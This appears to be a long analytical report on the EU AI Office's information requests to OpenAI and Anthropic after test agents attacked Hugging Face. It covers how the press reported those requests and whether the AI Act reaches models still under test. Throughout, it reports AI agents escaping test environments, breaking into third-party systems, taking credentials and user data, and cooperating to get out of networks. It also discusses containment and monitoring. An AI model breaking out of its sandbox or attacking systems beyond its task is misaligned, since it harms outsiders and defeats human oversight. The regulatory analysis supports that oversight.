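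The panel is well placed to help the AI Office judge the companies' answers because the Commission recruited experts in attacks by AI, model evaluation and the cybersecurity of AI developers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland chairs the panel, and its members include the Canadian deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Another member, Maarten Herbosch, had already co-written an analysis describing the Hugging Face attack as reportable under the Act.

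The Commission did not mention a formal alert from the panel, so the warnings seem to have been advice that the AI Office could use in writing its questions but did not have to act on.

### 14 October: the Dublin speech and the Euronews report

Virkkunen told the International AI Summit in Dublin on Wednesday 14 October that hacking and so-called rogue AI incidents undermine trust in the technology, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). A co-founder of Google DeepMind was also concerned, calling the recent incidents "early warning shots".

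Virkkunen also announced that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules on AI models and had sent requests for information. The subjects she mentioned were security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. She said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies follow the Act.

Virkkunen did not name any company in the speech, as Constantin points out. A Euronews article by Luca Bertuzzi that morning connected the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and to the two summer incidents. Bot Mutiny credits Virkkunen with disclosing that the two companies had received requests, but neither company's name appears in the passages it quotes from her.

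The Next Web had not independently verified the Euronews report when it published Constantin's article on 17 October. Bot Mutiny's article of 19 October summarizes the same report, so it adds no independent confirmation. The dpa report is better support, since it came first. A Commission spokesperson later discussed questions to both companies with the news site Rapporteur. There is therefore little doubt that the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, though what it asked is less certain.

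### What the questions covered

Virkkunen gave the Scientific Panel more detail on 9 October than she had given in Dublin. She said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics. According to Constantin, the first topic was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The other two were presumably external evaluation and monitoring, which Virkkunen had named in Dublin.

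| Who described the questions | Who received them | What they covered |
|---|---|---|
| Virkkunen, to the Scientific Panel on 9 October | Providers of the most advanced models | Three topics, including whether models can break out of their environments |
| Virkkunen, in Dublin on 14 October | Not named | Security, external evaluation and monitoring of use |
| Euronews, on 14 October | OpenAI and Anthropic | The two summer incidents |
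| A Commission spokesperson, in a Rapporteur report summarised on 24 November | OpenAI and Anthropic | The number of incidents, effects in the EU, changes in practice, and how hard new models are to monitor |

The question about environments is the most relevant to the attacks, but a yes or no answer would be of little use. Before 8 May OpenAI could have answered yes in good faith, because its agents had no direct internet access. Anthropic could have given the same answer about its hacking exercises until July, because it wrongly believed that they had no internet connection. To get a useful answer, the AI Office would have to ask how and how often each company checks its barriers, and what happens when a check fails.

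External evaluation may also be relevant to the incidents, because outside experts who had examined the companies' test environments might have found the weaknesses first. But the term can also mean testing what a model can do, and an evaluator hired for that might never look at the network the tests run on. Anthropic's exercises came from an outside company, Irregular, and that did not prevent the mistake with the internet connection.

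The question about monitoring how models are used is less relevant to the incidents, at least if the AI Office meant use by customers, as Virkkunen had described it in August. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not working for a customer. The question would be more useful if it also covered how a company's own staff use its models, because both companies had weaker monitoring in their tests than on their products.

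Virkkunen introduced her Dublin list with the words "issues such as", so it may be incomplete. It is also general enough that a company could answer questions on all three subjects by describing its policies, while saying almost nothing about what happened in July.

### The questions about the incidents themselves

Rapporteur's list is the most specific, but it may describe a later round of requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the report by the journalist Maximilian Henning, who wrote that the Commission had requested additional information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The newsletter appeared on 24 November and mostly covers recent news, so Henning's report probably dates from November. The word "additional" also suggests a follow-up, though it could mean information beyond what the companies had volunteered.

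The spokesperson said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which addresses the panel's concern about unreported cases. If the Commission asks this in a formal request, a company that negligently leaves out an incident risks a fine, even if it had no prior duty to report it. Unless the AI Office clearly defines an incident, one company might count every unauthorised connection while the other counts only successful break-ins, and the more open company would look worse.

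The Commission also asked where the EU had been affected. Euronews had already reported that the attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU, and an anonymous Commission official told the outlet that the attack had an impact on the EU market. The question suggests that the Commission still lacked a full account of the effects.

A third question was how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Both have already announced many changes, but a formal answer would be more valuable because the AI Office could hold each company to it. The office could also use the answer as a starting point if it later wanted binding commitments.

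Finally, the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Scientific Panel discussed the same subject at its meeting on 9 October. If the Commission's questions date from November, that meeting may have prompted this question.

### Why the AI Office wanted more than the companies had volunteered

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to Euronews, the office sent its requests after judging those documents insufficient. The office has not explained what was missing. The companies may have been evasive, or they may have supplied accurate documents that did not answer the officials' questions.

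Both companies had also published long accounts of their incidents by then. If the voluntary documents mostly repeated those accounts, the AI Office would have learned a good deal about how the agents broke in, but less about the items on Rapporteur's list, especially the effects in the EU.

With a formal request, the AI Office sets the questions and the deadline, and the companies no longer choose which documents to hand over. They can also be fined for a misleading or incomplete answer, but probably not for misleading or incomplete documents they volunteer.

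The request is also a step the AI Office must take before it can evaluate compliance under Article 92. It could begin such an evaluation only if the answers to a formal request were insufficient, so the gaps in the volunteered documents were not yet grounds for one.

Formal requests can make companies less candid than informal talks do, because a company that expects its answers to be used against it may have lawyers rewrite what its engineers would otherwise have explained freely. In August, Virkkunen suggested that companies in close dialogue with the Commission did not need a request. The October requests show that this holds only as long as the AI Office is satisfied with what it hears. Companies might conclude that volunteering documents gains them little, though doing so probably gave OpenAI and Anthropic some extra time.

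### Whether the requests were separate from those of August

Virkkunen's remarks to the Scientific Panel somewhat support the view that OpenAI and Anthropic simply received the August questionnaire. She said the first requests had gone to the providers of the most advanced models, and both companies clearly belong to that group.

A separate request is still the more likely explanation. The dpa report presented the demand as a response to the cyberattacks, and Stegmüller describes questions about security incidents in cybersecurity tests. None of the August coverage described the questionnaire that way. The AI Office could also have sent the companies the general questions first and specific ones later.

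If the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a separate request, Virkkunen's speech may have described the questions sent to the whole industry rather than the ones those two companies had to answer. The specific questions would then be known only from Euronews, dpa and the later Rapporteur report.

Her remarks included a question she had not mentioned in August, whether a model could break out of its environment. If the August letters included that question, the AI Office was asking the wider industry about containment within six weeks of the attack on Hugging Face.

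### The companies' response

Bot Mutiny notes that Euronews published no response from OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither company seems to have commented publicly on the requests in October, though both had discussed the incidents at length.

The companies' public silence is weak evidence of anything, because a company that must answer formal questions has good reason to avoid public remarks that might later conflict with its answers. The silence leaves open whether either company disputes the AI Office's right to ask. A company could object privately in its reply while still supplying the information, and the public would not know.

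### What is not public

The Commission has not published the requests. Besides the exact questions, several facts remain unknown:

- **When the AI Office sent them.** The dpa report shows only that it was by 9 October.
- **When the answers were due.** Without the deadlines, nobody outside can tell whether a company answered late or obtained an extension.
- **Whether they were "simple" requests.** Mätzler reports this title for the August letters, and the Commission may have used the same gentler form again.
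- **Whether both companies got the same questions.** OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier, while Anthropic's models went through an open connection, so identical questions would suit one case better than the other.
- **Which legal grounds the AI Office cited.** The letters must state them, so the companies know even though the public does not.

The legal grounds for the requests would reveal the most about the AI Office's intentions. A request based on the duty to report serious incidents would focus on what each company knew and when. One based on the duty to mitigate systemic risks would cover how the tests were designed and the decisions to keep running them.

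It would also help to know which models the request to OpenAI covers. A request limited to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, would avoid much of the dispute over models in research but would leave out most of the attack.

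## Request, investigation or proceedings: how European media reported the step

In October 2026, news outlets described the AI Office's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic as a demand for information, an investigation or official proceedings. The AI Office had demanded information but had not opened formal proceedings, a step the Commission takes when it is considering a fine. The letters are not public, so most readers had to rely on these reports.

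### The headlines

On 9 October dpa-AFX used the verb "fordert" ("demands"), as did Stegmüller in Hardwareluxx, a German computer hardware site. On 14 October Euronews reported that the EU was investigating, and several later articles relied on its account. By the end of that day the German IT news site Golem had reported official proceedings. Its headline survives in the article's web address, which aimo_admin (2026) shared in the German blog post *#naendlich #eu #openai #antrophic*. The next day, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported the opening of an investigation. Constantin covered the story for The Next Web on 17 October.

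| Date | Outlet | Headline | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | dpa-AFX | KI-Angriffe: Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic | AI attacks: Brussels demands information from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Mid-October | Hardwareluxx (Stegmüller) | Hugging-Face-Hack: EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic | Hugging Face hack: EU demands information from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 14 October | Euronews | EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents | Original in English |
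| By 14 October | Golem | Gegen Anthropic und OpenAI: EU leitet offizielles Verfahren wegen Hugging-Face-Hack ein | Against Anthropic and OpenAI: EU opens official proceedings over Hugging Face hack |
| 15 October | Punto Informatico | Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI | European Commission opens investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 17 October | The Next Web (Constantin) | EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports | Original in English |

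### How the wording hardened

The earliest report used the mildest wording. Foo's Reuters article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July that the Commission was talking to both companies. The Commission could not yet compel them to answer.

Outlets that relied on dpa stayed close to its wording in October. The Rhein-Zeitung, a regional newspaper, ran dpa-AFX's headline unchanged. A Swiss agency report, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), had a softer headline ("EU wants clarity from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI risks"). According to this report, dpa got the information from Virkkunen herself, in an interview for the European Newsroom, a network of news agencies. She had therefore discussed the two companies on the record days before her Dublin speech, in which she named neither.

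Euronews's headline was about a test of the rules, but the page's short description for search engines and shared links began "The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic". Both wordings were there when Euronews published the article at 10:35 and after it updated the article an hour later. The milder "first test" also appeared in the web addresses of the Italian, Portuguese and Greek versions. Someone who saw only a shared link could easily have concluded that the EU was investigating the companies.

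Golem was probably working from Euronews, and if so, it turned the investigation into official proceedings in its headline. The blog post that shared Golem's article contains little more than the link and some tags, one of which is "naendlich", roughly "at last". The blogger seems to have believed that the Commission had finally begun a case.

Punto Informatico named Euronews as its source. Its headline reported the opening of an investigation, but its subheading correctly stated that the Commission had asked for information. The article added that Virkkunen had confirmed the investigation in Dublin. She had said there that the AI Office had sent requests for information and that the Commission was ready to take further steps. Punto Informatico also wrote that the AI Office had sent the requests on the advice of the Scientific Panel. That order of events is doubtful, because Virkkunen told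 the panel at the start of its special meeting that the first requests had already gone out.

The German consultancy ctsd described the step as strongly as Golem did. Its *EU ermittelt* ("EU investigates"), published on 15 October 2026, announced a "formelles Verfahren" (formal proceedings). The page combines Euronews's detail that the companies' voluntary answers were insufficient with a phrase close to Golem's headline, so it may well retell reports that were themselves second-hand.

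Not every retelling of the Euronews report strengthened its claim. Constantin kept "investigates" but attributed it to Euronews in the headline, opened with Virkkunen's own words about requests, and told readers that The Next Web had not verified the report. Two days later Bot Mutiny, also working from Euronews, used the headline "EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic", which was more accurate than the description on the Euronews page.

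### Which descriptions fit the law

"Demands information" is a good description, because the AI Act's own term, "request", sounds more optional than it is. In August The Next Web quoted Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that refusing an information request "is finable on its own". Inside IT reports that several Chinese companies were also "verbindlich aufgefordert" (called on with binding force) to share information. "Demands" would be a slight overstatement if the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic were "simple requests" like those of August, because the Commission may have to follow up a simple request before it fines a company for not answering.

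"Is investigating" is defensible in the everyday sense, because officials were putting formal questions to two companies to find out what had happened and whether the companies had complied with the law. The Act also lets the Commission gather all its evidence before it opens proceedings, so it can investigate in this sense without a formal case.

However, news reports on EU enforcement often use "investigation" for the formal step. The Reuters report in Dunya News, for example, said on 10 October that the requests "could lead to investigations". A reader who knew that usage would take "the EU is investigating" to mean that the Commission had already taken that step. Euronews could have avoided this misreading by mentioning the requests in the same sentence.

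"Opens investigation" is harder to defend because it reports an event, and the AI Act has no separate step of opening an investigation between a request and formal proceedings. Punto Informatico's headline is correct only if sending the letters counts as the opening. Even then it may be wrong, because Inside IT discusses the two companies together with the requests that had gone to more than 30 firms. If OpenAI and Anthropic received their letters in that round, nothing new opened in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account, which dates the requests to October. That date fits better with the letters being separate from the earlier round.

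Reports that the Commission opened "formal proceedings" in October were wrong. The best evidence is a Commission spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing both companies' replies. Bloomberg also reported that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings, which it would not need to do if it had already opened them.

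Without the December statement, the claim in Golem's headline would have been harder to rule out. The rules do not require the Commission to report publicly on the status of proceedings, so the lack of an announcement in October proved little. But nothing Virkkunen said supported the headline. She had spoken of requests and of steps the Commission might take later.

German speakers normally use "ein Verfahren gegen jemanden einleiten" for opening a case against someone, and few readers would have understood the headline to mean that the AI Office had sent a questionnaire. The headline can be read more charitably, because "Verfahren" can mean almost any official procedure, including a letter from the AI Office under the AI Act. That reading does not work for ctsd, which called the proceedings formal.

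### The same change in December

The wording became stronger again on 4 December, within hours of a Bloomberg report that the Commission was planning formal investigations. That evening, Илюхин (2026) wrote for the Russian state news site Vesti that the Commission was investigating the attacks, under the headline *В Европе расследуют атаки "взбесившихся" ИИ-агентов* ("Europe investigates attacks by AI agents 'gone mad'"). Further down, the article quoted Bloomberg as saying that the companies could face investigations and that the decision might be delayed until January.

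Vesti's use of "investigating" was at least as defensible as Euronews's, since the AI Office was studying the companies' answers by the time Vesti published. But Vesti was wrong to attribute the description to Bloomberg, which had written about something that had not happened yet.

Other outlets described the step as still to come. Seyfferth (2026), in *Laut Bloomberg*, a report for the German site Dr. Web, wrote that the EU "plant Verfahren" ("is planning proceedings"). Stanciuc's headline for The Next Web was "EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports". The headline of the Cyprus News Agency's (ΚΥΠΕ) *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) put the companies "under the microscope of Commission investigations", but it credited Bloomberg, and in the text the agency said only that they were expected to face investigations.

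### The fine of 7%

The Reuters report in Dunya News described the legal stages more carefully than most, but it gave the maximum fine as 7% of a company's worldwide turnover instead of 3%. The 7% limit is for banned practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI or Anthropic engaged in any. The mistake may have happened because 7% is the highest percentage in the Act and probably the best known.

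The error more than doubles the possible penalty. For a fine in 2026, based on the companies' 2025 revenue, it would have this effect:

| Company | Limit at 3% | Limit at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $392 million | About $915 million |
| Anthropic | About $138 million | About $322 million |

A mistake in a news agency's report can spread widely because many outlets reprint the text unchanged. Inside IT, whose report came from a different agency, gave the correct limit of 3%.

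### The leak of 2024

The most confused account comes from ctsd, a consultancy in Tettnang, southern Germany. It describes the "Hugging Face hack" as a June 2024 leak of access tokens for Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where developers run small applications. A token is a kind of password that lets software use an account. According to ctsd, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had learned of this leak, which user data it affected and what they had done about it.

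ctsd's story cannot be right, because by its own dates the leak happened before the AI Act entered into force. ctsd also cites Articles 10, 13 and 15 as the legal basis, but those articles cover high-risk AI systems, and the case against OpenAI and Anthropic would rest on the rules for general-purpose models. The page also criticises a "Pflicht zur freiwilligen Auskunft" (a duty to provide information voluntarily), which is a contradiction in terms.

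The two incidents are easy to confuse because both were security breaches at Hugging Face that exposed credentials, and the company advised users to replace their tokens after each one. Hugging Face gave this advice as a precaution in July 2026, so ctsd's recommendation to replace tokens was sensible, although ctsd gave the wrong reason for it.

But the mix-up leaves out the most important fact about the case, which is that OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack. Anthropic's models had no part in it. In ctsd's version, both companies are suppliers whose models ran inside applications on a platform that somebody else had breached, and whose offence was saying too little about the breach. A company relying on ctsd's page would check its tokens and contracts but would not learn that an AI model under test had attacked anyone.

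### What readers of the stronger versions would get wrong

In October, the Commission was not yet considering a fine for specific conduct, and the case did not have to end in a formal decision, though Golem's headline implied both.

A request for information does not mean that the Commission has settled on a legal theory of how the AI Act applies to an internal test, though the same reader would probably assume that it had. Officials may be asking partly to work out whether the Act covers an incident.

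In December, Bloomberg reported a possible escalation to what would be the first formal proceedings over these incidents. Readers who believed that proceedings had been open since October would take the report for old news or a second case.

These mistakes could also cost money. Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing, and an investor who believed that proceedings were open and that fines were capped at 7% would have overestimated both how close a fine was and how large it could be. Business customers might have rushed to replace a supplier over a case that did not yet exist.

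The headlines named only two companies, which could also make the problem look smaller than it was. Punto Informatico reported that Virkkunen, in remarks to the Scientific Panel, also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models.

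## Does the AI Act cover a model that is still being tested?

OpenAI and Anthropic can answer the AI Office's questions and still argue that the AI Act does not apply to models that are still being tested. If they are right, the Commission has little to enforce. The Act probably covers tests of a model already on sale in the EU, but probably not a research model that its maker never releases. The summer's incidents involved both kinds of model and some in between.

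Lawyers had doubts about the Act's scope long before the incidents. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) said it was unclear how the law applies during development and how far its research exemption extends. Two months before the Hugging Face attack, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that legislators had not written the Act with agents in mind. The European Commission thinks agents need no category of their own, because the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to include them. That position doesn't establish when the duties begin.

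### The exemptions in the text

Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which sets the law's scope, contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that a company builds and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development activity on systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The Digital Omnibus changed other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but did not change either exemption.

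Article 2(6) is the narrower of the two. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) gives it the most detailed reading. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced AI models, and he wrote the paper seven months before the Hugging Face attack. He takes the word "sole" literally. On his reading, a model does not qualify if it also serves another purpose or was built for product-oriented research, which recital 25 in the Act's preamble treats separately from scientific research.

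The Act doesn't define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research aims to develop a product or improve its production. By analogy, training a small model to study one particular fault would count as scientific research, but work on better training methods for future products would not.

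GPT-5.6 Sol clearly fails this test, because OpenAI built it to sell. OpenAI's research model is a better candidate for the exemption, since only a few employees used it and OpenAI never meant to release it. But OpenAI uses tests like ExploitGym to decide what safeguards its products need, and an experiment in which the model gets onto the internet is hardly under controlled conditions. Pistillo admits that the analogy with chemicals has limits. Scientific research can be enormous in scale, as it is at the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law counts privately funded and applied research as scientific. A court that followed data protection law instead would find it easier to exempt OpenAI's research model.

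Article 2(8) exempts research activities, whatever their purpose, until the model is released, but it does not exempt the model itself. Article 3(63) does exclude some models, because its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The duties of Article 55 apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, so they do not cover a prototype that falls outside that definition, however capable it is.

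Recital 97 also supports the companies, because under it the duties for general-purpose models begin once a model is on the market. But the recital words the exception more narrowly than the article does, covering only models that a company uses before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A company that also used an unreleased model for ordinary office work would therefore lose the exception under the recital but might keep it under the article. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it.

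### Scannell's argument

Bot Mutiny quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews in October that "the AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks legislators never foresaw agents escaping during tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an escaped agent has been "put into service" and so falls outside the testing exemption.

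The agents' escape did not count as "putting into service". That term means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a user for first use or for the company's own use in the EU. OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face, and it had not built them to break into the company. The term also applies only to AI systems, whereas the duties in Article 55 apply to models.

His broader claim goes too far, at least as quoted. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, so it doesn't cover tests of a model that customers can already buy. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was on sale.

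Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face attack probably falls outside the duty to report serious incidents, because that duty applies to providers of models on the market and "the affected model was unreleased". The model that did most of the damage was unreleased, but Küsters also overlooks that Sol, another model involved in the attack, had been released.

Küsters's wider criticism still holds. Companies run their most demanding tests before release, so an exemption for that period removes the law's protection when a company knows least about what its model might do. He calls the gap structural and contrasts it with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in certified operations.

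Other lawyers are less certain than Scannell. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, finds that experts have yet to agree how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model under test. He attributes the difficulty to the AI Act being product legislation, which centers on when a company puts something on the market. An escaped prototype can harm people without ever being put on the market.

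### The Commission official and the virus

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different answer. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but if a model escapes the test environment and then affects the EU market, "the AI Act becomes enforceable". The official gave Hugging Face as an example. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

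This position has practical advantages, because it would leave alone the ordinary testing that companies need to do under the Act and let the Commission step in once a test harms outsiders. But it is harder to find in the text. Neither Article 2(8) nor Article 3(63) mentions the effects of a test, and both depend on whether the company has released the model.

The Commission could argue that attacking another company is not "testing", so the exemption ends where the attack begins. That is a fair reading of the word. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could solve ExploitGym, and few people would describe stealing credentials from Hugging Face's servers as part of that test. But this argument would only overcome the exemption in Article 2(8). The Commission would still need to identify a duty that the company had breached, and a prototype that Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of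 a general-purpose model remains excluded even if it attacks another company.

The comparison with a virus explains why someone would want some law to apply, but it does not show that the AI Act does. A virus leak falls under laboratory safety rules and liability law rather than the rules for medicines, because the laboratory has not put a medicine on the market. Article 2(8) seems to follow similar logic, because it requires exempt research to comply with other EU law. Legislators may have expected that law to deal with research that harms outsiders.

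The comparison also raises a problem for the official's own position. Authorities set rules for a virus laboratory's locks and filters before anything escapes, whereas the official promised not to enforce the AI Act until something had escaped.

The Commission has itself claimed more than this, telling Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including a potential loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with pre-training. On that view, a company could break the law by testing a dangerous model in an insecure environment, even if the model never escaped. The two statements are compatible if the official meant when the Commission would choose to use its powers, not when the duties exist. However, the phrase "becomes enforceable" doesn't quite fit that explanation.

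The RubyGems attack in May also suggests a broader reading of the Act. Soares writes that Brussels has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a report about the attack, and she describes that report as "required under the AI Act". If the Commission agrees, it already thinks the reporting duty can cover an agent that escapes from a test, but the description may be hers alone.

### Article 55 and the life of a model

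The Commission's best textual argument comes from Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, placing on the market or use. The word "development" would add little if providers could ignore everything that happens before release. The duty to notify the Commission about a model with systemic risk supports the same reading, because it can arise before training has finished.

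The companies could reply that "development" refers to risks that arise while a model is being developed but affect customers later. For example, a model trained to be very persistent may keep working around obstacles after its release. On this narrow reading, a provider must deal with such risks when it sells the model, but has no such duty while the model is still in the laboratory.

The Commission rejected that reading in its July 2025 guidelines, which treat a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the provider's later work on the model, before or after release, never produces a new one. That work includes fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. Another company that modifies the model can become the provider of a new model if it uses more than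 a third of the original computing, but this threshold does not apply to the original provider.

The guidelines are hard to reconcile with Article 3(63). If a model in development is not yet a general-purpose model, the duties for general-purpose models cannot easily apply to it from its first day. A middle reading would avoid the contradiction by making a company responsible, once it releases a model, for how it managed the risks throughout the model's development, including before release.

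In Anthropic's fourth case, for example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine in January 2026. If the model had not yet launched, Anthropic could have claimed the exemption at the time. After launching it in the EU, Anthropic would have to show that it had properly managed the risks of development, and the break-in would be relevant evidence.

Under the middle reading, the Act would not cover a model that never reaches the market, such as OpenAI's research model, which the company has stopped using. The Act would then cover the product that played the smaller part in the attack but not the more capable model that led it, which is a strange result. Pistillo similarly warned that if the law exempted general-purpose models that companies use only internally, it could apply to less capable AI while leaving out the most capable.

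The Commission is not entitled to rewrite the definition just because applying it gives a strange result. Its guidelines are also not binding, and in them it concedes that "a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary".

### Whether an escape counts as real-world testing

The last sentence of Article 2(8) removes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. At first, this seems to solve the Commission's problem, because another company's servers are real world conditions.

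Article 3(57) of the AI Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the Act. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* adds that such testing involves human participants, whom the Act calls "subjects", and needs prior approval from the authorities. The users whose email addresses Opus 4.7 downloaded had not agreed to take part in any test.

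An accidental escape does not fit this definition well. It is temporary and takes place outside the simulated environment, but OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face and was not using the attack to check whether a system conformed to the Act. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models, so the Commission could argue that ExploitGym was partly a compliance exercise, but the escape would still not be part of that exercise.

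Anthropic's tests come a little closer to the definition because its models had an internet connection from the start, but Anthropic did not know this and had designed the exercises as simulations. The evaluations in which it deliberately gave Claude live internet access, which it suspended in October, fit better. Even those tested a model's abilities, whereas the definition covers testing an AI system for its intended purpose.

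The last sentence of Article 2(8) may also be there just to stop companies from claiming that real-world trials of high-risk systems are exempt. The EU AI Act's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions* sets rules for trying out these systems, such as those that rank job applicants, on real people before the systems go on sale. Recital 25, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, supports this reading because it preserves the "provisions on" real-world testing and does not mention general-purpose models there.

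Even if a court had accepted the Commission's reading, it would only have removed the exemption in Article 2(8). The exception in Article 3(63) lacks the final sentence of Article 2(8), which says that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

### When the model, or an earlier version, is already on sale

The release date matters most in the dispute. Once a model is on the EU market, Article 2(8) no longer applies, the exception in Article 3(63) has ended, and the duties of Article 55 are in force. The company cannot avoid those duties by returning the model to internal testing. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol tested in July had fewer safeguards than the one customers get, but under the guidelines both are the same model.

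The order of events could still matter. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, after its agents had been getting out of tests for months. Anything Sol did before its launch could fall within the exemption, unless the Commission can rely on the guidelines or the middle reading. The AI Office would also need the EU launch date, which is the one that counts.

Where a model is released matters because it can be in commercial use elsewhere without being on the EU market. Its maker could then claim the exemption in Europe for a product that American customers were already paying for. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, was at first available only to selected organisations in English-speaking countries.

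The Act could also cover OpenAI's research prototype if OpenAI developed it from the same large pre-training run as a model already on sale in the EU. The guidelines would then treat the two as one model, so the prototype would count as already on the market, and OpenAI could no longer call it a separate model in research. This argument fails if the prototype came from a new run. The public does not know whether the two models share a run, but the AI Office can ask OpenAI.

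Treating related models as one could also weaken the Commission's case. If the prototype shared its pre-training run with a model that was on the market before August 2025, that model's later deadline of August 2027 might also apply to the prototype. A company that lost the argument about research could then claim its duties had not started yet.

Pistillo describes how a general-purpose model can count as placed on the market without being sold. Under recital 97, this happens when the model's provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, which the provider can do by using the system itself. An agent is a model plus tools, so it is normally an AI system. A company whose staff used its own agent for their daily work might therefore have placed the model on the market.

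This argument is stronger for routine internal use than for tests. Pistillo accepts that Article 2(8) exempts research and development before any deployment, internal or external, though he finds it unclear which activities that includes. The company's own use must also take place in the EU. A few researchers using OpenAI's prototype in California would not be enough, but it might be enough if some of their colleagues used it from a European office. Recital 97 also exempts some purely internal uses.

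### Risk assessment during internal research

Bloomberg reported another theory on 4 December. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. The Commission has not published this argument, so its details are unknown.

This approach has one clear advantage over the comparison with a virus: it concerns what the company did, whereas an escape can happen even to a careful company. The Commission would ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed the risk before letting the tests continue. There is good evidence on that point, since OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July despite the warning signs of the previous weeks.

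The Commission could argue that OpenAI failed to assess the risks of the research itself. That argument would be hard to make for the prototype, because the duty to assess systemic risks applies only to general-purpose models, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

Or it could claim that OpenAI failed to use what it learned in its tests when it assessed the risks of a product. This claim does not require the Act to cover the tests. A company that discovers during exempt research that its agents cooperate to break out of a network has learned something about any similar model it sells. If it then releases such a model without updating the risk assessment, it may have breached Article 55 for that product.

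OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It concluded that the safeguards on its products would have detected the attack, so customers may never have faced the same risk. But the Commission does not accept that safeguards remove a model's systemic risk, and it could still fault OpenAI for not assessing the evidence properly. The Commission would also have to show that the risk was systemic at EU level, which is easier for agents that can take over a central platform than for an agent that deletes an account.

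The theory is weaker against Anthropic. Its staff did not know before July that their tests were connected to the internet, and nobody had recognised the January break-in. The Commission would have to argue that Anthropic should have known from records it held but had not examined.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code of Practice, which is clearer than the Act about the period before release. Pistillo points out that it requires signatories to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before the model is on the market. Signatories also agree to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The two companies have therefore promised to do much of what the research exemption might otherwise excuse them from doing.

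Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, told Soares that regulators could check whether the companies are keeping these promises. He also wants regulators to clarify what they can require, which might include cutting a model's internet access until its maker fixes the safety problems. Cutting access would address July's failures more directly than a recall, which a company can avoid by switching to a different model.

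However, the code cannot extend the Act, because the legal duty comes from Article 55. If Article 55 does not apply to a prototype, a company that breaks a promise about the prototype breaches only the code, and Article 101 provides no fine for that.

It would also be unfair if signing the code of practice brought unreleased models under the Act. Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, so it would have lighter legal duties than OpenAI for the same experiment. Companies would then have a good reason not to sign.

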